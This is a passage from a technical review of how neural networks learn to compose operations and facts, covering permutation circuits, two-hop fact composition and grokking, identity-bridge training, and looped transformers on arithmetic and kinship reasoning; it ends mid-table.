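If both shuffles involve the same place in between, the two numbers cancel and the unit outputs zero. If instead the first shuffle moves the object from place 5 to place 4, but the second fills place 1 from place 2, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4, and the unit signals that the object from place 5 does not end up in place 1. Hidden units in these networks turn negative sums into zero, so a second unit with the signs reversed has to detect mismatches that give a negative sum. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of starting and final places, are enough to identify any permutation of five objects.

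This is closer to relational composition than matrix multiplication is. The intermediate place acts as a bridge entity, and the unit checks that the two relations are consistent at that place. But the place never appears as a separate intermediate result that later steps could use.

Stander and colleagues tested their account on 128 networks. Removing all the hidden units that didn't fit the pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of them. Reversing the signs of both inputs also had no effect, but reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero because the numbers no longer cancelled. They also replaced the activation function that sets negative sums to zero with one that makes them positive. Networks rarely benefit from such a change after training, but these made smaller errors. This makes sense if each unit only needs to distinguish zero from nonzero sums.

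Two groups had explained the same kind of network differently, and both had supporting experiments. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups had described real properties of the hidden units but neither had explained how the units worked together. Chughtai and colleagues hadn't shown how the hidden units multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues' account specified when the two numbers cancel but placed few limits on the sums when they don't, and those sums also affect the answer.

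In the combined explanation, the matrices move a small set *B* of vectors among themselves. For the most common representation, *B* contains five evenly spaced vectors, which the matrices rearrange just as the permutations rearrange the objects. The score for answer *z*, given permutations *x* and *y*, is

f(*z*) = −Σ<sub>b,b′∈B</sub> b<sup>T</sup>ρ(*x*<sup>−1</sup>*zy*<sup>−1</sup>)b′ · max(0, a<sup>T</sup>(b − b′))

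where a is a fixed vector. If *z* is correct, *x*<sup>−1</sup>*zy*<sup>−1</sup> is the permutation that changes nothing, and the first factor is largest when b and b′ are the same vector. But then the second factor is zero, so the largest penalties disappear. For a wrong answer, large penalties fall on pairs of different vectors and lower the score.

### Measuring how much an explanation covers

Wu and colleagues also introduced a stricter test of explanations for these networks. Researchers who understand a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. Under the combined explanation, an ideal network treats all pairs of permutations alike, so a program needs to check only one pair. The program then calculates how far the real weights differ from the ideal ones and whether the difference could change any answers.

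For 100 networks trained on five objects, checking every pair took 2.2 seconds on average, and the proof took 0.75 seconds. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. A similar proof that relied on Stander and colleagues' explanation guaranteed nothing for any network.

Many of the failures had identifiable causes. Some networks lacked units for certain pairs of vectors, and in others the vector a varied from unit to unit. These networks still fitted the earlier descriptions of single hidden units, so researchers might not have noticed that they worked differently without attempting the proof. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained.

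A failed proof doesn't show that an explanation is wrong, because the program's estimates may have been too cautious. But Wu and colleagues also found a weakness in the evidence from interventions. They repeated Stander and colleagues' experiments on a network that could not have worked in the way described, and the results pointed in the same direction as before.

The analyses of search and shuffling haven't passed a test this strict. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their network on shuffled lists of links but studied only inputs that list the links from the leaves upwards. They report that the network seems to use similar mechanisms for other orders, with different registers. For paths of more than five links, they showed that the registers matter, but they didn't show how much of the accuracy comes from joining pieces and how much from guessing.

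### The same task, different networks

An algorithm recovered from one network may not describe another, even one with the same design. Li and colleagues found that changing only the order of the training data could change whether a model used parity. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between using parity and using pairing alone. Pythia models tended to use pairing alone if they had already trained on ordinary text, and parity if they started from random weights.

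Earlier training could also push a model towards one method. Models that first learned to predict parity went on to use it for the full task. When Li and colleagues instead trained models first on artificial documents in which certain permutations tended to occur together, the models always learned to use pairing alone. Both methods solve the task at the training length, so final accuracy at that length would not have shown which one a model had learned.

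Chughtai and colleagues found similar variation across 50 networks trained on permutations of five objects. All seemed to use the same general method, but they differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. Most learned parity and one particular set of 4 × 4 matrices. Another set of the same size was much less common. Wu and colleagues later suggested this was because the common set can work with as few as five vectors and 25 hidden units, while the other needs ten vectors and 100 units.

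These networks are also unusually easy to study. Researchers could list every possible input to the permutation networks, and the search networks had only one attention head per layer. Saparov and colleagues' method requires a separate run of the network for every feature it changes in every example, and they say it needs further work before it can handle larger models. They suggest that a language model might merge sets of facts in the same way, with each fact's hidden state storing what follows from it, but they haven't tested this.

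## How composition arises or fails to arise during training

The circuit of a finished network doesn't show how training produced it, so researchers study the training process, often using a smaller task in which a network must combine two facts it has memorised. Suppose Ana's employer is Orbis, and Orbis has its head office in Lima. These facts can be written as (a, r<sub>1</sub>, b) and (b, r<sub>2</sub>, c). The composed question (a, r<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>2</sub>) gives the network "Ana", "employer" and "head office", and the answer is "Lima". The question contains neither Orbis, which is called the bridge entity, nor the two facts, so the network has to retrieve both facts from its weights in a single pass.

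Training covers every single fact and some of the composed answers. The withheld answers are of two kinds:

- **New combinations of combined facts.** Both facts occur in composed training examples, but never with each other.
- **Combinations that use facts seen only alone.** Training includes the fact that Orbis has its head office in Lima, but no composed example depends on it.

A general composition step would work for both kinds, because it could use any fact equally well, however the network learned it. But networks often master the first kind and fail completely on the second.

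### Memorising first and composing later

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) used a generated dataset with 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 20 facts per entity. Of the 40,000 facts, 5% appeared in training only individually. The other 38,000 can be combined to give about 720,000 composed answers. In one main run, the training data included about 274,000 of these, or 7.2 for each of the 38,000 facts.

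An eight-layer transformer fitted over 99% of its training data within about 14,000 steps. Up to then, its accuracy had never exceeded 9.2% on new combinations of facts that it had seen combined with other facts in training. With about 50 times as much training, it became almost perfect on these combinations, a clear case of grokking. But its accuracy on combinations of two facts that it had seen only individually stayed at zero, even after two million steps.

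The delay depended on the ratio of composed answers to single facts. With 18 composed answers per fact, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data, but that ratio covers about 95% of all possible combinations, so few were left to infer. Changing the number of entities at a fixed ratio didn't affect the delay relative to fitting, and accuracy on combinations of facts seen only individually stayed at zero.

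### Two lookups in different layers

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit with interchange interventions on one hidden state at a time. In the finished network, the first five layers look up Ana's employer, store "Orbis" at the position of the word "employer", and keep "head office" at its own position. The last three layers use both to look up "Lima".

At the start of grokking, the logit lens could already find the bridge entity in a hidden state, but replacing that state had little effect on the answer. The network was probably recalling most composed answers directly. The effect of replacing the state grew strongly during grokking, which suggests that the upper layers were learning the second lookup, from the bridge entity to the answer.

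Wang and colleagues explain the change by the cost of storage. If there are *F* combined facts and φ composed answers per fact, the two methods must store roughly:

- memorising everything: (1 + φ)*F* items
- two lookups: at most 2*F* items, because some facts need one copy in the lower layers and another in the upper layers

With *F* = 38,000 and φ = 7.2, one method stores about 312,000 items and the other 76,000. Training usually penalises large weights, so it should gradually favour the method that stores fewer items. This account predicts that grokking will happen earlier with a higher ratio or a stronger penalty, and it did in both cases. But the number of stored items is only a rough measure of how large the weights need to be.

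The same account explains the failure, because training does not push the upper layers to store a fact that never comes second in a composed example. On questions about facts seen only alone, the lower layers still found the right bridge entity, but the upper layers had not stored the fact needed next. When Wang and colleagues made the lower and upper layers share weights, the network eventually learned to answer these questions.

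### Comparisons need only one copy

The same kind of network did succeed at comparisons. Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 entities values for 20 attributes, such as age, and trained the network to judge which of two entities had the higher value or whether they were equal. A tenth of the facts appeared in training only on their own, never in a comparison. After grokking, the network could use these facts in comparisons too.

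A comparison also combines two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other. The lower layers retrieve both values at the same time, and the upper layers compare them, so one stored copy of each fact is enough.

In a harder version, the training data didn't include the values of some entities, only how they compared with others. The network correctly answered 99.3% of questions about pairs of these entities, where guessing would score 33%. It had inferred most of the missing values, so, as in transitive inference, it could compare two values without working through a chain of comparisons.

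### The second fact is the bottleneck

If the storage account is right, a fact seen only alone should still work as the first fact in a question, because the lower layers hold it. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested each position separately and found this pattern:

| First fact | Second fact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Combined | learned after memorisation |
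| Seen only alone | Combined | learned later still |
| Combined | Seen only alone | never learned |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | never learned |

Removing certain facts from the second position in all composed training examples made the network fail on questions that needed those facts second, even though it could use the same facts first. In these experiments, the network could use a fact as the second step only if the fact had appeared as the second step in a composed training example.

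A network trained only on composed answers, and never on the single facts behind them, still learned to answer questions that combined those facts in new ways, but it took longer.

Ye and colleagues also ran an interchange intervention to test whether the network used the bridge entity. If it did, moving the hidden state for Orbis into a question that ended in "founder" should change the answer to the founder of Orbis. The intervention worked mainly in the middle layers, at the position of the first relation, and almost never before the network had begun to generalise.

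Here too, the network could not always use a value that researchers could decode from its hidden states. During the second stage of training, it could answer questions that combined facts in new ways if it had already seen those facts in other combinations, but not questions that began with a fact it had seen only alone. Ye and colleagues could still decode the correct bridge entity for the latter questions 81% or 99% of the time, depending on the method. Later in training, hidden states that represented the same bridge entity came to point in similar directions, whichever fact had led to them. Accuracy rose along with this clustering, so the upper layers may need the bridge entity in a consistent form, but this evidence is only correlational.

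### The same split in ordinary sentences

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, repeated the test with short biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. A typical question asked for the birthday of someone's friend. One group of people appeared in training texts that composed facts, and the other appeared only in texts that stated single facts. Each person's friend and enemy belonged to the same group as that person.

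A GPT-2 model trained without composed texts answered 97% of single-fact questions about the second group correctly, but only about 1% of two-fact questions. Karmim and colleagues tried nine ways of adding to the training texts. The best gave 76% accuracy on two-fact questions about people in the first group who were left out of the final question-answering stage, but accuracy for the second group never rose above 2%.

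In several of the nine conditions, the models also forgot many single facts about the second group, which could explain some of the failures but not all of them. In the best condition, the model got 82% of single-fact questions about this group right, so if it could compose facts and its errors were independent, it would have scored around two-thirds on composition questions.

The 76% result is weaker evidence of composition than it seems, because the earlier training texts contained composed facts about the same people, so the model may have remembered some answers. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the training taught associations with particular people rather than a reusable procedure. The results on three-fact questions support this reading. Accuracy was at most 2% for both groups, and a network that could apply its lookup step to its own result should have done better.

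Added texts that left out the friend's name helped, but texts that gave both the friend's name and birthday didn't help on their own. Texts without the name are more like the test question, but they also make it easier to associate a person directly with the final answer.

### The identity bridge

A network may learn two unrelated representations of a name, one for producing it as an answer and one for reading it in a question. Training on "Ana's employer is Orbis" teaches the network to produce "Orbis", and training on "Orbis has its head office in Lima" teaches it to respond to "Orbis". Neither example requires the two representations to match.

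Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, confirmed this mismatch by copying the hidden state for "Ana, employer" into the place of "Orbis" in a question about its head office. The network couldn't produce the right city. They then added *identity bridge* examples to the training data, in which the network receives a bridge entity, such as "Orbis", and has to repeat it. With these examples, networks could answer composed questions even though training contained no composed answers.

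To explain why, Lin and colleagues analysed a simplified one-layer model that adds up a contribution from each input word:

score(*y*) = Σ<sub>t</sub> W[x<sub>t</sub>, *y*]

Here W[x<sub>t</sub>, *y*] is how much the input word x<sub>t</sub> favours the output *y*. The relation words favour a type of answer, such as companies or cities, and the names determine which one:

| Name in the question | Favours, without identity examples | Favours, with identity examples |
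|---|---|---|
| Orbis | Lima | Orbis and Lima |
| Ana | Orbis | Orbis and Lima |

Nothing in training directly associates Ana with Lima, but gradient descent in this model tends to produce a matrix W built from few distinct patterns. Once the row for Orbis gives high scores to both Orbis and Lima, the simplest way to make Ana's row give Orbis a high score is to reuse that pattern, which also raises Lima's score. Lin and colleagues proved that, in the simplest version of the task, this model answers every composed question correctly if the training data includes the identity examples and every one incorrectly if it doesn't.

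This solution is a shortcut, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. The model never looks up where Orbis has its head office when it answers a question about Ana, because training has associated Ana directly with Lima. This works as long as Ana is associated with only one city. If questions can also begin with her bank, her school or her landlord, she is associated with several cities, and favouring all of them doesn't identify the correct one. In the experiments, accuracy was close to 100% with one possible first relation and fell steadily as the number rose to nine. The accuracy of standard GPT-2 models fell in much the same way as that of the one-layer model.

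Penalizing large weights more strongly, or starting training with smaller weights, recovered much of the lost accuracy. These changes also brought the hidden state for "Ana, employer" closer to the one for "Orbis". A network that does two real lookups would need these states to be similar, but their similarity doesn't prove that it does them.

### Putting facts in the second position

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, tried to make the missing facts available to the second lookup without adding composed examples that used them. In a composed question, the network usually holds the bridge entity at the second input position and receives the second relation at the third. They therefore presented each single fact again with a meaningless placeholder in front, which put "Orbis" second and "head office" third.

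In a small dataset of 200 entities and 20 relations, this change to the training data eventually raised the accuracy of a GPT-2-style network with ordinary, separate layers from near zero to 100% on combinations of facts it had seen only individually. The failure that Wang and colleagues found is therefore not inevitable in this architecture.

Venuto and Venuto then removed parts of the training data to find out what had made the difference:

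- When only the facts seen only alone had the new format, the network failed on them. The combined facts needed it too.
- When all the combined facts but only some of the others had the new format, the network partly succeeded.
- When training contained no composed examples, the network couldn't answer composed questions of any kind. Adding identity examples didn't help in this setting, which had 20 possible relations at each step.

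The first result rules out the simplest explanation, that a fact only has to appear in the right position. Venuto and Venuto suggest that composed examples teach the network to use the combined facts in the second lookup, and that the shared format leads it to process the other facts in the same way. This is a hypothesis about the hidden states, but their only evidence for it is accuracy curves.

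The result is also less certain at the scale Wang and colleagues used, with 2,000 entities and 200 relations. At that scale, accuracy on facts seen only in isolation began to rise but hadn't reached 100% when training ended, and presenting only some of these facts in the new format failed completely.

### Grokking without the circuit

Researchers often treat the delayed jump in accuracy as a sign that a network has switched from memorising to composing. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, show that this inference can fail in both directions. They used the logit lens to track the bridge entity in transformers that share weights across layers, which can learn to combine facts that appeared only individually in training.

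With the usual training data, the network fit its training examples after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to consistently find the right bridge entity for questions about facts it had seen only on their own. Its ability to use that entity settled only after about a million steps.

He and colleagues avoided the delay by adding composed examples that paired each of these facts, in both positions, with a combined fact. They still withheld every combination of two of these facts. Within 300,000 steps, all of the network's correct answers to the withheld questions passed through the right bridge entity. The researchers conclude that the path for combined facts exists early in training, and that grokking gradually connects the remaining facts to it.

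When the added examples used these facts only in the second position, accuracy still jumped after a long delay, but the logit lens no longer showed the right bridge entity in the middle layers, a pattern that He and colleagues call "fake grokking".

The logit lens can miss an entity, but a second test also distinguished the fake-grokked networks from those with the circuit. He and colleagues fine-tuned all the networks on 2,000 new facts. The fake-grokked networks memorised these but didn't learn to combine them with old ones. Networks with the circuit could quickly answer questions in which the new fact came first. When it came second, they found the bridge entity but not the answer, so even these networks hadn't learned a step that worked immediately on any fact they knew.

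The claim that grokked and non-grokked networks follow the same path depends largely on whether the bridge entity is readable, but Ye and colleagues showed that a network may not use the entity even when it is readable. The claim is more convincing because He and colleagues found that both kinds of network transferred equally well to new facts. However, it applies only to networks with shared weights. In the standard network that Wang and colleagues traced, the second lookup seems to have developed during grokking.

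### Joining a lookup to an addition

*Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) studied a task that combines two different operations. In a typical problem, "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", the network has to look up the value of b and then add 19. Sums wrap round at 59, as hours do at 12. The training data left out about 30% of the possible pairs of numbers, in every form, and never included certain variables on one side of the sum.

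A transformer with two attention layers and one head in each got 99.4% of problems with withheld number pairs right, and 99.6% of problems with variables on a new side. It works as follows:

- In the first layer, each number in the list takes in the name of the variable before it, and the final position takes in the two items to add.
- In the second layer, the final position attends to the numbers whose variable names match, or directly to any number that the problem states.
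- A small network after the second layer adds the two numbers, using the same kind of rotation as the clock example for permutations.

The hidden state that enters the addition step is almost the same for "b + 19", where b = 17, as for "17 + 19". When Exoo and colleagues ran this step by itself on every pair of numbers, it was right 99.94% of the time. The network therefore has one addition module for both stated and looked-up numbers.

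In the main run, the network first learned a module for adding plain numbers, by about step 5,000. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, its attention to variables changed sharply, and accuracy on problems with variables jumped. The network still made errors when one variable appeared on the side withheld from training, until it corrected its attention to that variable around step 15,000. A second run had similar jumps at different times.

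Exoo and colleagues also worked out why gradient descent would connect the lookup to the existing module. They assumed that the first layer and the addition module were already in place, and that the second layer initially attended only to numbers in the sum. They then calculated how one training step on problems with a single variable would change the second layer's attention weights. When there are far more numbers and positions than variables, the largest term is proportional to

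Σ<sub>v</sub> u<sub>v</sub>(u<sub>v</sub> + p)<sup>T</sup>

where u<sub>v</sub> is the form in which the first layer copies variable *v*, and p marks the final position. In the simplified model, these vectors are at right angles to each other and have length 1. If the problem asks about b, this term adds 2 to the attention score of a number labelled b and 1 to that of a number with any other label.

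The addition module makes this term large. If the sum is b + 19 and the correct answer is 36, attending to 17 raises the score of 36, so the gradient increases attention to 17. The value of b and its position vary from problem to problem, so their effects mostly average out, but the two copies of the variable's name always match, so the effect of that match accumulates.

The proof covers one step of training and sequences with only one assigned variable, so it doesn't explain the whole run. But it suggests why composition succeeds here and fails in the two-fact task. The addition module receives looked-up numbers in the same form as stated ones, so what it has learned from stated numbers applies immediately. In the two-fact task, the network learns single facts in its lower layers but needs them again in its upper layers. *Assign and Add* doesn't test recursion, though, because the network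 never uses one sum as an input to another.

### Composition before analogy

Abilities can also appear in a fixed order without one being a component of the other. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on two groups of entities with identical patterns of relations. Composed questions required combining two facts, and analogy questions asked for an entity's counterpart in the other group. The network first fitted its training data, then answered withheld composed questions, and finally inferred withheld counterparts.

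A very strong penalty on large weights prevented the network from learning analogy but not composition. Composition improved steadily with network size, but analogy did not. Once the network had learned analogy, it could turn entities into their counterparts by adding roughly the same vector to each.

All the withheld composed questions used facts that also occurred in other composed examples, so this test leaves out the harder case of facts seen only alone. The test also may not require composition. In the default setting, each group has ten entities and 90 directed links, with labels drawn at random from 10,000 relations. Almost every label occurs on only one link in a group, so a network can usually find the answer from the last relation and the group, without identifying the bridge entity. Minegishi and colleagues found that accuracy on composed questions also rose along with training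 accuracy when there were only 100 relations, which makes this shortcut less reliable, so the shortcut may not be the full explanation. But the network may have learned "composition" before analogy partly because the composed questions had an easier solution.

### From small networks to large models

Training curves can show that a network learned one ability before another, and interventions repeated during training can show when its mechanism changed, but neither can establish that large language models go through the same stages. Wang and colleagues' network needed roughly 1,100 passes through its data to compose reliably, far more than language models normally make through their training text. Its training data also strictly separated facts that appeared in combinations from facts that appeared only alone. Ordinary text may not have this division, because a well-known fact appears in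 many contexts.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that pretrained language models failed to combine two invented facts learned through fine-tuning, but could combine an invented fact with one learned in pretraining. An experiment with only invented facts would have wrongly suggested that these models can't compose facts in a single pass. Pretraining may have already made the facts it taught available wherever the second lookup takes place. Lin and colleagues point out that pretraining also teaches models to repeat text, which may give them something like an identity bridge.

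Karmim and colleagues found the same failure in GPT-2 models with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters, so size made no difference within that range. They leave open whether long texts that mention related facts together could replace explicit composed examples.

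## Networks built to reuse the same step

An ordinary transformer can run out of copies of a composition step, as the tree-climbing network of Brinkmann and colleagues did on longer paths. It can also store a fact only in layers where the second lookup can't use it, as in the two-fact experiments. A network that applies the same weights at every step avoids both obstacles. If it handles larger problems, the separate copies probably limited the ordinary transformer, but if it still fails, reusing weights isn't enough by itself.

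### One equality module, used three times

Hierarchical equality, (w = x) = (y = z), requires three comparisons. The network in the interchange experiments could have learned each one separately. In their 2020 study of sameness, Geiger and colleagues built a network that had to use the same module for all three.

They first trained a network with one hidden layer to judge whether two objects match. They then applied its trained weights to the left pair, to the right pair and to the two resulting hidden states:

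h<sub>1</sub> = ReLU([w; x]W + b)
h<sub>2</sub> = ReLU([y; z]W + b)
h<sub>3</sub> = ReLU([h<sub>1</sub>; h<sub>2</sub>]W + b)

Here [w; x] lists the numbers for both objects side by side, W and b come from the simple task, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output layer from the simple task converts h<sub>3</sub> into an answer. All the test objects were new to the network.

| Network | Hierarchical examples needed for top or near-perfect accuracy |
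|---|---|
| One hidden layer, trained from scratch | nearly 100,000 |
| Two hidden layers, trained from scratch | more than 20,000 |
| Equality module used three times | no more than 2,000 |

These counts leave out the examples used to train the module on simple equality, and the networks differed in size. But in a separate experiment, learning simple equality took only a little over 1,000 examples, so the reduction in examples still looks large.

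Even with no training on the hierarchical task, the reused module did better than chance. But its early accuracy was high when the correct answer was "false" and low when it was "true". One possible reason is that the module's hidden state holds more than a truth value. Geiger and colleagues describe a hand-built module that detects a match by subtracting the objects in both directions. If each object were a single number, the hidden state for (w, x) would be w − x and x − w, with negative values set to zero:

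| Left pair | Right pair | h<sub>1</sub> | h<sub>2</sub> | Do the states match? | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 8, 8 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | yes | true |
| 3, 3 | 5, 2 | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | no | false |
| 5, 2 | 1, 7 | 3, 0 | 0, 6 | no | true |

The module gets the last row wrong because the two pairs are mismatched in different ways, and it treats that as a difference between the pairs. This was also the hardest case for the trained networks, even after more training. To compose its own results, a module must be able to use its outputs as inputs, and training on single comparisons doesn't require this. The tree-shaped networks for arithmetic learned to do it because their training included nested brackets.

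Geiger and colleagues wired the three comparisons together by hand, and they acknowledge that this assumes the task's structure instead of having the network learn it. Their result shows that a learned comparison can extend to its own outputs with little further training, but not that a network would learn on its own when to apply the comparison again.

### Passing messages around a Sudoku grid

A network can also repeat one learned step many times. An early example comes from Palm, Paquet and Winther (2017), in *Recurrent Relational Networks*, who used it to solve Sudoku puzzles. Each of the 81 cells has a hidden state and exchanges messages with the 20 other cells in its row, column and box. At step *t*, cell *j* updates its state like this:

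m<sub>j</sub><sup>t</sup> = Σ<sub>i</sub> f(h<sub>i</sub><sup>t−1</sup>, h<sub>j</sub><sup>t−1</sup>)
h<sub>j</sub><sup>t</sup> = g(h<sub>j</sub><sup>t−1</sup>, x<sub>j</sub>, m<sub>j</sub><sup>t</sup>)

The sum covers the cells connected to *j*, and x<sub>j</sub> is what the puzzle originally gives for cell *j*. Both f and g are small networks, and they are the same for every cell and step. For example, if a cell contains a 7, its messages can rule out 7 for its neighbours, and this may then settle another cell.

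During training, Palm and colleagues ran the network for 32 steps and compared its output with the finished solution after each step. This rewards the network for reaching the solution early and staying there, but doesn't specify what a half-solved grid should look like. On the hardest puzzles, which start with 17 digits, the network solved 94.1% after 32 steps and 96.6% after 64, while a version with only one step solved none.

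The gain from extra steps suggests that the network learned a procedure that keeps working for more steps than it was trained on. However, every puzzle had 81 cells, so the test doesn't show whether the procedure works on larger structures.

A network may also have a loop without needing it. Palm and colleagues trained a network that solved all 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of simple questions about short stories. They found that one step of the loop was enough, although the hardest questions depend on three facts. They suggest that the network exploited accidental patterns, or gathered all the facts at once and did the rest of the reasoning in its output layers.

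They therefore designed a test in which a question names one of eight coloured shapes and asks which shape is reached after a number of jumps, each to the nearest shape not yet visited. A one-step network could answer questions with one jump, but its accuracy fell sharply with more. The repeated network was generally accurate if it had at least as many steps as the question had jumps, which is much better evidence that the steps carried out successive parts of the computation. Even this test had accidental patterns that made questions with six or seven jumps easier than those with four or five.

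### Running the same transformer layers again

Like the network in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, a *looped transformer* runs the same block of layers repeatedly, using the output of each pass as the input to the next. It can therefore make more passes on a harder problem.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) treats chain of thought as a kind of loop too. It shows that a looped transformer can in theory reproduce a written chain of thought if each pass changes only the appropriate positions. This result does not establish what looped transformers learn in practice.

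Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, tested what they learn on networks of arithmetic problems. Some variables have given values, and the others depend on earlier ones through addition, subtraction or multiplication, with all results wrapping round at 23. An efficient method works out one level of the problem per loop:

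| Loop | Values found |
|---|---|
| 1 | a = 20, b = 2, c = 6, d = 14 |
| 2 | e = a + b = 22; f = b + c = 8; g = c × d = 15 |
| 3 | h = e × f = 15; i = f − c + g = 17 |

Every loop performs the same step of finding the values that an equation needs and combining them. The networks trained on problems with up to 32 variables and then had to solve problems with up to 128. An answer counted as correct only if every value was right.

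The successful design had four elements:

- **Repeated layers.** The number of loops grows with the number of levels in the problem.
- **Supervision at every loop.** After loop *t*, training penalises an error in any value that can be worked out in *t* levels or fewer.
- **Discrete states.** After each loop, the network has to choose a definite value for each variable, as well as a definite label for each kind of symbol. It then turns these choices back into hidden states for the next loop.
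- **Error correction.** During training, the researchers occasionally replace some of the values with wrong ones, so that the network learns to repair mistakes.

With all four, the network was almost perfect at every size tested, including problems four times as large as any in training.

### What the loop supplies and what the supervision supplies

Altabaa and colleagues also trained networks with only some of these elements:

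| Network | Trained on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | final values | fails beyond small problems |
| Looped transformer, number of loops not adapted to the problem | final values | slightly better, but also fails beyond small problems |
| Transformer that writes out its steps | written steps | nearly perfect up to 32 variables, then fails soon after 40 |
| Looped transformer | values at every loop | better than writing out steps, but gets worse as problems grow |
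| Looped transformer with discrete states | values at every loop | much better on large problems |
| Looped transformer with discrete states and error correction | values at every loop | nearly perfect up to 128 variables |

Repeating the layers wasn't enough, since the looped network trained only on final values failed on many problems even at the training size. The supervised networks did much better, but they also adjusted the number of loops to the problem, which the first network didn't do. This comparison therefore can't separate the effect of supervision from the effect of adjusting the number of loops.

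The effect of discrete states is clearer because two of the networks differ mainly in whether they have them. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that without discrete states, small errors build up from loop to loop until the hidden states no longer resemble those in training. Rounding each state to a definite value removes small errors before they accumulate. A discrete state can still be wrong, which is why adding error correction helped further.

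This network had much more help than one trained only on questions and answers. Its designers chose an algorithm, gave the network separate slots for variables, operations and values, and supplied the correct intermediate results during training. The experiment shows what a transformer can do with a suitable procedure. It also shows that an ordinary network with enough depth could still fail because final answers give it too little guidance.

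### The same lookup on every loop

Altabaa and colleagues examined a network with a block of two layers to find out how it carried out each step. For an equation that adds three variables, the work takes place at the position of the result:

- In the first layer, attention copies the names of the three variables to that position.
- In the second layer, attention uses each name to find where an earlier equation computed that variable, and copies its value.
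- A small network adds the three values and wraps the total round at 23.

The addition uses the same kind of rotation as the clock example for permutations, with 23 hours instead of 12.

The procedure closely resembles the one in *Assign and Add*, except that one sum can become an input to another. Once the network computes a variable's value, any equation that names the variable can use it on the next loop. The same lookup works for stated and calculated values, and for equations near the start or end of a long problem. This explains how the network could handle problems larger than those in training.

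### Learning a repeatable step from answers alone

Later work suggests that a looped network can sometimes learn to extend its procedure without supervision of the intermediate values. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, used a block that keeps a state for every pair of items, as FloydNet does. To update the pair (*i*, *j*), it tests every possible intermediate item *k* and counts those that pass:

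N(*i*, *j*) = Σ<sub>k</sub> A(*i*, *k*) · B(*k*, *j*)

A and B are learned tests that output 1 or 0. For "Is X an ancestor of Y?", they could check whether X is an ancestor of some person *k* and whether *k* is an ancestor of Y. In the version that generalised best, each loop passes on only yes-or-no bits, and the next loop rebuilds the state from the input and those bits.

Mohsenvand trained this version on ancestor questions about at most 16 statements, with only "yes" or "no" as the target answer. A language model with fixed weights read the individual sentences. From each of six random starting points, the trained blocks answered every test question correctly, including those about 1,000 statements. On a simpler task about who was older, a version that carried ordinary real numbers from loop to loop fell to 71% accuracy with 256 facts.

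When a block carried real numbers, extra loops could even make its answers worse. On a map of 250 towns, one such block correctly named the previous town on the shortest route for 62% of the towns after three loops, but only 11% after 80. The version with discrete bits eventually got every town right. This supports Altabaa and colleagues' explanation of why errors grow with the number of loops.

The network didn't have to learn everything from answers, because its block is already built to join two relations through an intermediate item. In the ancestor task, its bits could turn on but not off, and in the map task a fixed rule added up the distances. On 30 textbook algorithms, a more general version trained only on answers averaged 97.0%, compared with 96.6% for FloydNet, whose published figure includes ten tasks trained with hints. Intermediate targets are therefore less essential than Altabaa's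 experiment might suggest, at least when the architecture supplies much of the right structure. Mohsenvand, the paper's only author, says that AI systems produced its code, proofs and drafts.

Reusing a step doesn't determine which algorithm a network learns. The blocks on the 250-town map extended their routes by one road per loop. In a logic task that required following chains of implications, blocks trained with few loops roughly doubled their reach with each loop, as a network that combines neighbouring pairs would. In an earlier run that allowed more loops and used a higher learning rate, a block learned a rule that worked for chains of about 24 to 31 implications and no further, however long it ran.

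One of the blocks trained on ancestor questions also moved along the chain, and needed 2*k* loops for *k* statements. It was correct on 3,000 random problems when it could run until its bits stopped changing, but it failed on chains of four statements when limited to the number of loops the test allowed. A looped network with a low score may therefore have learned a correct procedure but run for too few loops.

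### Right rules applied to wrong relations

Mohsenvand's experiment with CLUTRR's family stories shows that a network can compose relations correctly even when it has misidentified them. A seven-billion-parameter language model read the relation between each pair of people named near each other. The block then combined these relations using a table of rules it had learned from the answers to two-link stories, such as "wife" and "son" making "son".

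When the block received the correct relations instead of text, it learned exactly the benchmark's 62 rules. It then correctly answered all 826 test stories with five to ten links, after training only on stories with at most four. Mohsenvand had tried four earlier versions of the training method on the same test stories, so this score isn't fully independent. But it shows that the difficulty with text was mostly in extracting the relations.

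The language model read 88.6% of the stated relations correctly, but it also reported relations between many people who weren't connected in the story. The block therefore gave each relation a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the language model's probability for it, and chose the answer with the lowest total penalty. If "wife" has a probability of 0.9 and "son" 0.8, deriving "son" from them has a total penalty of about 0.33. This method answered 56.5% of the test stories correctly after training on two to four links, and 60.6% after training on two and three.

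Mohsenvand then trained a small linear map to read the relations from the language model's last layer, using only the answers to the stories and keeping the language model and the rule table fixed. Accuracy rose to 64.6% and 66.6%, but the map read only 76.5% to 79.1% of the stated relations correctly, compared with 88.6% for the language model itself. The map had started using its own codes for relations, made of relation names that never appear as stated links, and the table combined these codes into the right answers.

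An invented example with ordinary kinship words shows how this can happen:

| People | What the story says or implies | What the map reports |
|---|---|---|
| Kenneth to Stella | wife | son |
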